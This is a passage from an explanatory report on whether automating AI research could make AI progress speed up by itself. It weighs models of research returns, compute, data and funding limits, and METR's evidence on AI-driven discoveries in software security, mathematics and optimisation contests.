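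The speed of progress is also a poor guide to whether it has crossed the threshold. If a company doubles its spending on research, its models improve faster, but in Burtsev's basic model the reproduction number stays the same, because the company also reaches the harder problems sooner. A process that has just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary progress for some time. The time it takes to build the next model also limits how fast the effect can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and six months between models, the extra progress from an improvement grows by at most 44% a year, however many researchers the company has.

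Burtsev also shows that an industry can cross the threshold when no single company has. For example, two companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.8 on their own, and each might also gain 0.3 of an improvement from every improvement the other makes, through published papers or staff who change jobs. Their combined reproduction number would then be 1.1. Even good measurements inside one laboratory could fail to show that the industry has crossed the threshold.

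### What expert skill could add

In both models, whether progress speeds up by itself depends on how much the next improvement in AI adds to research. A PhD-level score does not measure this. Imagine two laboratories whose AI systems both match people with doctorates on every available test. At one, the next ECI point would let the system take over the design of experiments, raising research effort by 20%. At the other, the system already writes all the code the researchers can use, and the next point would add 3%. By Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15%, only the first laboratory's progress would be speeding up by itself, though both systems have the same scores.

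Each improvement in AI may start to become more valuable around the point where it reaches expert skill. A model below expert level can only assist researchers, but once a model can do a researcher's job, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a report from September 2026, describes a feedback loop in which AI systems expand the research workforce as they get better and faster at AI R&D, and that workforce then builds still better AI systems.

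Amdahl's law supports the reply. If AI does its share of the work instantly and people still do half, automating another 5% of the total makes research 11% faster. Once people do only a tenth, automating another 5% of the total doubles the speed, a percentage gain about nine times as large.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the value of an ECI point, which leads to the same conclusion. Older data imply that one extra point raises an AI workforce's output about as much as adding 15% to 30% more copies of the model would. The effect on research as a whole depends on how much of the research AI does, which they approximate by AI's share of research spending. If running AI researchers takes a tenth of the budget, one point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. If it takes half, one point adds 7.5% to 15%, and if it takes all of it, 15% to 30%. By this method, AI would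 have to account for at least half of research spending, and possibly all of it, before the loop reached the 15% threshold.

The method probably underestimates the strength of the loop. Its data are from 2023, and it leaves out that better algorithms also make each copy cheaper to run, which Cunningham and colleagues show could be enough to make progress speed up by itself. Still, the method gives a reason to expect the value of a point to rise as AI takes over more of the work.

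So the reply is a good one, but it depends on models being experts at AI research, including the parts that exams don't test. If models become expert coders but stay weak at choosing experiments, a company can run a million copies and still have to wait for a few people to decide what the copies should do.

### If AI did all of the research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that AI can already do every part of AI research and ask what would follow if the number of chips stayed the same. They do not address when AI will reach that point.

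They explain the answer with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers. At first, one researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing in this case, because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last but there are only twice as many researchers to write them.

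If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first still takes two months, but the second takes one and a half, and the third a little over one. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds eight months, so in theory AI would become infinitely efficient by then. Physical limits would stop it somewhere, but Eth and Davidson see no reason to think that those limits lie just above human ability.

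The two cases differ in the return to research, meaning whether a doubling of research effort produces at least one doubling of efficiency. When AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency doubles the research workforce, so the other two links in Cunningham and colleagues' formula multiply to 1 and only the return matters. Their estimate of the return, about 1, would then be at the threshold. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop is too weak today mainly because AI still adds too little to research, and full automation would remove that weakness.

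Eth and Davidson think the return is probably higher than 1. They cite Epoch AI's estimates of 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for a branch of reinforcement learning. These estimates cover only efficiency gains, so Eth and Davidson raise them to account for new capabilities and for improvements made after the main training, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower that to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made the past gains with a growing supply of chips, and a fixed supply would limit their experiments.

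Outcomes differ greatly across that range. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With a return of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but AI software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. With a return of 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and the fifth takes under five days.

Training time might hinder this speedup, since a new model can take months to train and research advances don't help until the training is done. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can use a factor of three to finish sooner and the remaining factor of ten to build a stronger model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one. This seems right as long as progress is fast enough to allow both, but training wouldn't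 get shorter at a company that put every gain into larger models.

The evidence for any particular return is weak. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated it for three areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their estimates ranged from below 1 to well above it, and they found the data on both research effort and results very imperfect. The estimates therefore can't settle whether progress would speed up by itself, which depends on whether the return is above 1.

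### If people keep part of the work

Tadepalli objects to treating AI research as a single quantity. In the Jones model, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led development of the original GPT models, and enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do, and finds that progress can accelerate with a fixed supply of chips and staff only if two conditions hold at once.

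First, the share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink fast enough. Otherwise those tasks limit overall progress, however quickly AI does the rest. Second, AI has to become cheaper to run fast enough. Otherwise automating another task only divides the same number of AI researchers among more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return for each condition, and both have to be above 1.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate the share of tasks AI can do. If AI can do every task up to a certain length, a longer horizon means less work left for people. From the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the threshold, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

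The return for running costs is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. This estimate is based partly on the compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, which fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year among models that anyone can download. After combining this with three other estimates, Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year and growth in the research staff of leading laboratories at about 2.4-fold. The rate at which the compute needed for a PhD-level score falls is therefore one of the most useful numbers available for judging acceleration, although the score itself is weak evidence.

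Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges are only meant to cover the existing evidence. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth accelerated, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Within this model, better data on running costs would therefore do more than anything else to settle whether progress accelerates.

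The model may be too optimistic because it leaves out compute for experiments. It may also be too pessimistic, because it would count AI that chose research directions far better than any person only as a gain in efficiency. It is still a reply to one version of the PhD argument, since even if AI keeps taking over expert tasks at the recent pace, progress need not speed up by itself unless running those AI experts also keeps getting cheaper quickly enough.

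### Loops that run through the wider economy

All of these calculations hold the supply of chips fixed. That isolates the effect of software, but in practice better AI earns money that companies spend on more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of feedback. Advances in one field of research help others, as when better software helps engineers design better chips, and higher output pays for more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive if all the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none could do so alone.

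In their simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the research in other fields, and economic growth still becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Automating 5% of other research is a far weaker assumption than automating all of science, but the simulation also assumes full automation of software research, which PhD-level scores don't establish.

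Wider loops are also slower. Software can improve as soon as somebody finds a better method, while a chip factory takes years to build. But according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, there is stronger evidence for the chip loop than for the algorithm loop. Leading AI companies have been increasing their computing power about three- to fourfold a year and their revenue about four- to fivefold.

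## Limits set by computing power, data and money

A company whose models can do expert research can copy its researchers, but not its chips, power stations or good training data. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies about an extreme scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times faster than a person, giving the company 900 times as much research labour. Forethought concluded that a shortage of compute for experiments would probably slow progress, because finding better algorithms often takes expensive trial runs. The size of the slowdown depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments.

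### Ten times the researchers, the same chips

Economists often describe this trade-off with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. If *K* is compute for experiments and *L* is research labour, the total research effort is

*F* = (*γK*^*r* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The weight on compute, *γ*, is between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which Kwa used for code and other work, here measures how easily labour can replace compute. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*).

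In an example with equal weights, both inputs start at 1, and labour then rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. If labour and compute are perfect substitutes, *r* is 1 and effort is the average of 1 and 10, which is 5.5. In the Cobb-Douglas case, effort is √10, or about 3.2. If *σ* is one half, *r* is −1 and effort is 1/(½ + ½ × 1/10), or about 1.8.

| *σ* | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 900 times the labour | Ceiling |
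|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 450 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top three rows differ by a factor of about three with ten times the labour, and by a factor of more than 200 with 900 times the labour. The value of *σ* therefore matters moderately while AI gives researchers modest help, and much more if AI can do all of their work.

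A ceiling would still allow progress, but it would rule out most versions of the self-sustaining acceleration described above. In the third row, research effort doubles and after that grows only as fast as compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that when *σ* is below 1 and the chips stay fixed, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set one off. If *σ* is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, their condition for an explosion is that the return to research exceeds 2 instead of 1.

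### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure *σ* from how AI companies respond to prices. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to staff. If compute can easily replace staff, companies should have shifted heavily towards it.

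The estimate of *σ* was 2.58, which means that when labour doubles in price relative to compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, plentiful AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments close in size to the best current models, which have grown enormously. They replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a value of zero means that extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more of these large experiments.

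The estimates conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages, and wages shrank as a share of spending. Measured in raw compute, companies moved towards the input that was getting cheaper, as they would if it were a good substitute for staff. But if the input is measured in experiments, they spent a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, as people do when they can't replace it.

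Both versions have serious problems. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. The high estimate also drops to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. The low estimate rests on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the data could not have shown a company learning to manage with fewer. Whitfill and Wu warn that the low estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes both of them, call the findings inconclusive.

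Company budgets offer another way to estimate the effect of extra labour. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research money sensibly, an input's share of the research budget equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including about $4.1 billion on training compute and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Even if all of it went to researchers, labour would make up only 41% of the $7 billion spent on research, and in the Cobb-Douglas case ten times the labour would raise research effort about 2.6 times. Labour's share would be higher if the projections behind these figures left out stock-based pay. Budget shares also don't show whether *σ* is above or below 1, so this estimate is more reliable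 for modest increases in labour than for a 900-fold one.

### Small experiments and large models

The usual reply is that good researchers don't need so many large experiments. If a trial at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, the compute for one full-size run is enough for a thousand trials. AI systems doing research, with plenty of time to think, could also choose better experiments and design them more carefully.

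Whitfill and Wu allow for this with a multiplier on the number of experiments, and find that a fixed multiplier does not change whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Learning from small trials raises the starting level of research effort but not the ceiling. To keep raising the ceiling, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. It might, but the small results would also have to hold at full scale.

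Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some of the most important algorithmic improvements don't show their full benefit in small experiments. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the newer components cut compute by less than half. Together, the tested changes cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate savings. Including published estimates for improvements they didn't test brought the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

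They then trained models of several sizes and found that most of the missing gain depended on scale. The largest part comes from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM design after 2017. In their experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch improved efficiency by a factor of 352.

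Another part of the gains comes from a correction to how companies divide compute between making a model larger and training it on more text. Influential advice from 2020 favoured size too heavily, and a 2022 study corrected it. At 2023 scale, the correction contributed a factor of 3.7. Measured logarithmically, the transformer and this correction make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues can explain. The explained gains total a factor of 3,360, leaving a further factor of 6.5 unexplained.

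Part of what researchers have measured as progress in algorithms may be due to growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of models that all use the same method, each trained with more compute than the last. The series gets 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all when compared with ordinary transformers. The 63% assumes that compute grows about fourfold a year, as it has for notable models. If compute only doubled each year, the figure would fall to about 27%.

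Slower growth in compute would therefore slow algorithmic progress too. This dependence on compute is also a reason to doubt the return to research of about 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use. They attribute all efficiency gains to research, so if growing compute produced some of them, the return to research with a fixed stock of chips must be lower.

Gundlach and colleagues add that the next method as important as the transformer may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test. In one of their two main cases, the transformer already beat the LSTM at small scale, so a small experiment would have shown which was better and only underestimated the margin. In the other, the mistaken advice of 2020 came partly from studying models that were too small, and researchers took two years to correct it. AI researchers restricted to small experiments would probably find many real improvements,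 but would sometimes be confidently wrong about large models.

These findings rest on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the study had only 29 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards, and the factor of 352 is sensitive to small errors in estimating how LSTMs improve with size. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the progress since then.

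### Where the computing power goes

AI companies evidently think experiments are worth a lot of money. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for trial runs of various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and models it never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent 22.6% and 12.3% of their R&D compute spending on final runs.

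By these figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on everything else as on final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was only a third of training compute. The sources may count different things as training. The estimates of *σ* depend on changes over time, so a wrong ratio would affect them little if the ratio had stayed the same for ten years, but there is no evidence that it did.

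An episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers want to run more experiments than their chips allow. In August 2026 the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems. According to OpenAI, computing power for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% during the following week, and experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A company would probably find some use for chips it has already paid for in any case, but most of this capacity was reused within a week.

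AI can ease the shortage of computing power by reducing waste. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining runs achieve between 15% and 35% of their chips' theoretical speed, and experiments usually do worse because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time. Agents are already good at reducing this kind of waste. But even perfect software would make a run at 35% less than three times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect gains of this kind to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part AI can easily improve is nearly perfect, and then depends again on whatever AI has not improved.

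Otherwise, companies need more chips. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. But growth in the capacity added each quarter has slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually fall to that rate too.

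The leading companies have grown faster than this. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, ending 2025 with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used as a common unit. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving customers, a larger share than the year before, so researchers also compete with users for chips.

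An AI company can increase its computing power faster than the world's supply grows only by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the chip industry could expand the world's supply.

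### Whether AI can make its own training data

Better data may have contributed as much to recent progress as better methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". On this view, much of the apparent improvement in training methods comes from better selection of pretraining text and from expensive collections of examples and tasks for the later stages. Faster research into algorithms would then help less than expected from the efficiency figures, unless AI could also supply the data.

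The evidence on pretraining only partly supports this view. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of text collections in which most older ones were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, though the makers of a newer collection claim a tenfold gain. That gain is substantial, but much smaller than the transformer's at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering text gives a one-time boost, since a company can remove the bad pages only once. They also mention a 2024 study's opposing argument that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data, in which case data need not run short.

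Training material is less limited for the later stages of training. AI can already help make reinforcement learning tasks for programming. For example, one model could break a working program and another could try to repair it, with the program's original tests used to check the repair. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can check any number of proofs. Cunningham and colleagues think the supply of training material can expand and that AI could automate some of the work of making it, but they note that people are only beginning to learn how to build good training tasks.

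Tasks that teach research judgement are much harder to make. To score a model's choice between two training experiments, somebody has to run both, perhaps at large scale, and wait for the results. This kind of data is therefore scarce partly because compute is scarce. A score that needs less compute, such as another model's rating, would risk teaching the model to make choices that get high ratings rather than choices that work.

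Data limits would therefore probably affect some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms while its broader abilities lag because there is too little data. Someone looking only at coding and mathematics might then greatly overestimate how fast AI was improving at everything else.

### Paying for more chips

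The largest cloud companies will spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even this will not meet demand. The price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% between the start of the year and May. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

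Companies may not be able to keep increasing their spending like this. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings or raise money from lenders and investors. Investors can change their minds much faster than a company can build a data centre. Axios reported in April that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had already reduced demand for its shares.

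Electricity and local opposition are also obstacles, though so far neither has stopped computing capacity from growing. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, and the company forecasts more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. That is about an eighth of what the cloud companies will spend this year. Even so, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

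Small delays still add up. A company that quadruples its compute every year has 64 times as much after three years, while one that triples it has 27 times as much.

Revenue from better models helps ease these limits. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, largely because of demand for models that write code and carry out tasks. Revenue pays for more chips, which can be used to build still better models. If PhD-level models are useful enough to lawyers, engineers and programmers, they can therefore speed up AI progress even if they contribute little or nothing to AI research.

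Cunningham and colleagues think this loop clearly operates inside individual companies. But they point out that investors, not customers, provide most of the money AI laboratories spend, so compute can grow faster than revenue when investors are optimistic and slower when they are not.

The size of the world economy also limits the growth of compute. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies can no longer expand their share of the world's compute, quadrupling their compute every year would require total spending to more than double annually, even though chips keep getting better value. Three doublings would bring spending to about 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically. Otherwise, the growth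 of compute has to slow within a few years. Constant spending would still add chips for years, though, and companies could keep training new models on the chips they had.

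## Where AI has sped up discovery and where it has not

If AI is making research much faster, discoveries should be arriving faster too. Many kinds of discovery leave a public record, and Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR gathered all the records they could find for *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026). They looked for a change in slope around January 2026, when they thought AI's effects might become visible. Reports of software flaws had risen sharply and solutions to mathematical problems had risen somewhat, but seven records of progress on optimisation problems showed no clear change.

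This method avoids having to decide how much credit AI deserves for each discovery. If AI helps a mathematician who never mentions it, the help still shows up in the total. But the total also reflects anything else that changed at about the same time. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

### Software flaws

A vulnerability is a fault in a program that an attacker could use, for example to steal data. METR counted the vulnerabilities disclosed in several widely used products, including cURL, which transfers files, and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections. The last column is based on the assumption that disclosures continue at the same pace for the rest of 2026.

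| Product | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

Not all of the extra flaws are trivial. At cURL, the number rated above "low" severity rose from two in 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026. Across METR's sources, though, serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones.

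The credits link 15 of the 36 cURL flaws to AI, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's. They probably understate AI's role, because people who find flaws don't have to say what tools they used. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the increase (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). By one tally in that article, 97,664 flaws had entered the main public catalogue by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Microsoft's rise seems to have begun in June, not January, since it averaged about 100 flaws a month before June and disclosed 1,415 in its October release (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

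It is less clear how much these discoveries matter. Hinton reports that Cisco's security unit, Talos, found a 105% rise in published flaws in a year, but only a 37% rise in additions to the US government's list of flaws used in real attacks. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found exploitation had grown by almost 100%. Attackers can take months or years to use a flaw, so neither figure is final.

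### Mathematics

Growth in the number of papers is hard to interpret. Mathematicians posted an average of 368 combinatorics papers a month to the main public archive in 2025, then 377 in January 2026 and 743 in July. But *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found in June that papers on the same archive did not seem to contain more results, whether measured in theorems, tables or figures.

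Lists of open problems that mathematicians drew up in advance are a better measure, because nobody can add easy problems to them afterwards. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100, and people solved just under two a year between 2019 and 2025. METR counted three more solutions in the eight months or so after Green revised the list in December 2025. AI produced two of the three, and one of the three solved only half of a problem. If solutions came at random at the old rate, a period that long would have three or more a little over 10% of the time, so METR was right to call this kind of evidence weak.

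Much stronger evidence came in October, when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system had tried about 4,000 problems and that 63% of the 372 results, or about 234, are full solutions. It puts the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. The system produced no result on about nine problems in ten, but no earlier year comes close to 234 solutions in a single release. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. That problem is on both Hilbert's list from 1900 and the Clay Institute's from 2000, two famous lists that METR had found too short to show any trend. AI has therefore now clearly sped up mathematics as well as the discovery of software flaws.

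### Optimisation problems

In an optimisation problem, people compete to improve a single score, such as a program's running time. Two of METR's seven series are contests to train a neural network as quickly as possible. The network is a small language model in the NanoGPT speedrun and an image classifier in the other contest, which uses a collection of small pictures called CIFAR-10. An AI system from the company Hiverge holds the CIFAR-10 record, which it cut from 2.59 seconds to about two. That is a good result, but people made improvements of similar size in earlier years.

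The chess program Stockfish has the clearest record of software progress. A volunteer project plays 20,000 games between each development version and the same old version on the same hardware, so any gain must come from better software. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. Developers have credited a language model in only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

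Four of the other series were unlikely to show a change in 2026. The latest figures for Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling, are from its 2025 release. Nobody has improved the record for a data compression prize since October 2023. The best proven limit on how quickly a computer can multiply large tables of numbers has improved six times since 2010, most recently in 2024. MIPLIB, a public library of hard planning problems, is updated in irregular batches. The finding of no acceleration therefore rests mainly on Stockfish and the two training contests. METR also finds the NanoGPT series hard to judge, because progress picked up in September 2025 and some contributors may have used AI without saying so.

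### Spending, secrecy and poor data

METR suggests four reasons AI might have sped up some fields more than others: how much people spend on using it in each field, how hard the work is for AI, how much discoverers disclose, and how good the data are. METR planned a follow-up on these reasons, but its *Notes* page had not listed one by mid-November.

Spending explains part of the difference. In April, Anthropic announced that it would donate up to $100 million worth of access to one of its models for finding and fixing software flaws. METR estimates that all the human labour in the first two years of the NanoGPT contest was worth about $250,000. But more money might not have helped much in the contest. METR quotes the researcher Jerry Tworek as saying that people have already used a great deal of AI on it with little result.

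Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to judging progress in AI research than in other fields. Someone who finds a flaw in Firefox has to report it before it can be fixed, and mathematicians get credit for a proof by publishing it. But a company that discovers a better way to train models benefits more if competitors don't know about it. Progress on training methods could therefore be speeding up inside AI companies without showing up in published research.

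OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped make text generation over 15% more efficient, and in November it published figures showing unusually fast pretraining gains since early 2026. Anthropic limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with building frontier models, so outsiders who try to improve training methods may have a weaker tool than Anthropic's own staff.

Progress on Stockfish has not sped up either. Secrecy doesn't explain this, since the project is open source and its contributors gain nothing by hiding improvements. Poor data don't explain it, since the tests are consistent and frequent. The remaining explanations are spending and the difficulty of the work.

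### What it costs to check an idea

If one idea in a hundred works, finding a good one takes about 100 tests. That costs about $100 if each test costs $1, and about $10 million if each costs $100,000. AI can make the ideas themselves almost free, but that saves very little when testing them costs $10 million.

Software flaws and proofs are like the first case. A researcher can check a suspected flaw by attacking a copy of the program and seeing whether it crashes or reveals data, and Lean can check a formal proof without any expert reading it. A new method for training frontier models is closer to the second case. METR notes that a company may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before it knows whether the method works at full size. Small trials are much cheaper, but Gundlach and colleagues found that they can be misleading about large models.

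Answers that are easy to check also help with reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026) reports that over the preceding 18 months, training models against checkable answers became much more popular and announcements of discoveries by language models steadily increased.

But easy checking can't be the whole explanation. A NanoGPT training run takes less than two minutes and a computer can test a new version of Stockfish by playing games, yet neither record shows a clear acceleration. One difference is that more easy work was left in finding software flaws, because nobody had thoroughly searched a lot of old software, whereas contributors have been removing Stockfish's inefficiencies for over a decade. Progress is also counted differently, since every new flaw adds to the total but a faster program counts only if it beats the best one so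 far.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm. If a share *s* of them is within the robot's reach, the share still on the tree is

*s* × e^(−*hx* − *ry*) + (1 − *s*) × e^(−*hx*)

Here *x* is the money spent on people and *y* the money spent on the robot, while *h* and *r* are the rates at which people and the robot, respectively, find apples. The first term is for low apples, which both can pick, and the second is for high apples, which only people can pick.

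Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 40 of them low. The robot picks half of the remaining low apples for each $1,000 spent on it, and people pick a tenth of all the remaining apples for each $1,000 spent on them.

| Budget | Apples picked by the robot alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| $2,000 | 30 | 19 |
| $4,000 | 38 | 34 |
| $5,000 | 39 | 41 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 65 |

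The expenditure horizon is METR's term for the budget at which the robot and people do equally well, which is about $4,600 here. An owner who can use both should start with the robot and switch to people after about $2,000, because the next $1,000 would pay for picking five apples with the robot or seven with people.

After the switch, people still pick a tenth of the remaining apples for each $1,000. The robot has put the owner ahead, but progress returns to its earlier rate until someone builds a taller robot. In this analogy, each new AI system gives a one-off speed-up, whereas most other models of AI research predict a lasting one.

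In January 2026 a group of researchers reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at very little cost. METR would have expected the technique to speed up optimisation in general, but found no sign that it had. If the apple-picking model is right, this is because a first sweep finds most of what the AI can reach, leaving very little for a second sweep with the same AI.

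Fields that have sped up may run out of easy discoveries too. Talos expects the surge in software flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), worries that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". But a better model can bring more problems within reach. When AI had helped solve about fifty of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Tao guessed that the next big advance in models might add a few more. OpenAI's October release had results on hundreds of open problems across most broad areas of mathematics.

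Cunningham and Shetty treat their model as a simplification, which covers AI that works alone and leaves out AI that helps people work faster. A human discovery may also bring new improvements within the AI's reach, and companies release models so often that the separate jumps may look like a smooth curve. Progress could still become self-sustaining if each doubling of an agent's time horizon let it add more than one doubling to the next generation's. That depends on how many easy improvements are left. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that relatively few remain in pretraining, because trials are slow and expensive, and that more remain in the prompts and software tools used with a finished model.

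### The NanoGPT speedrun

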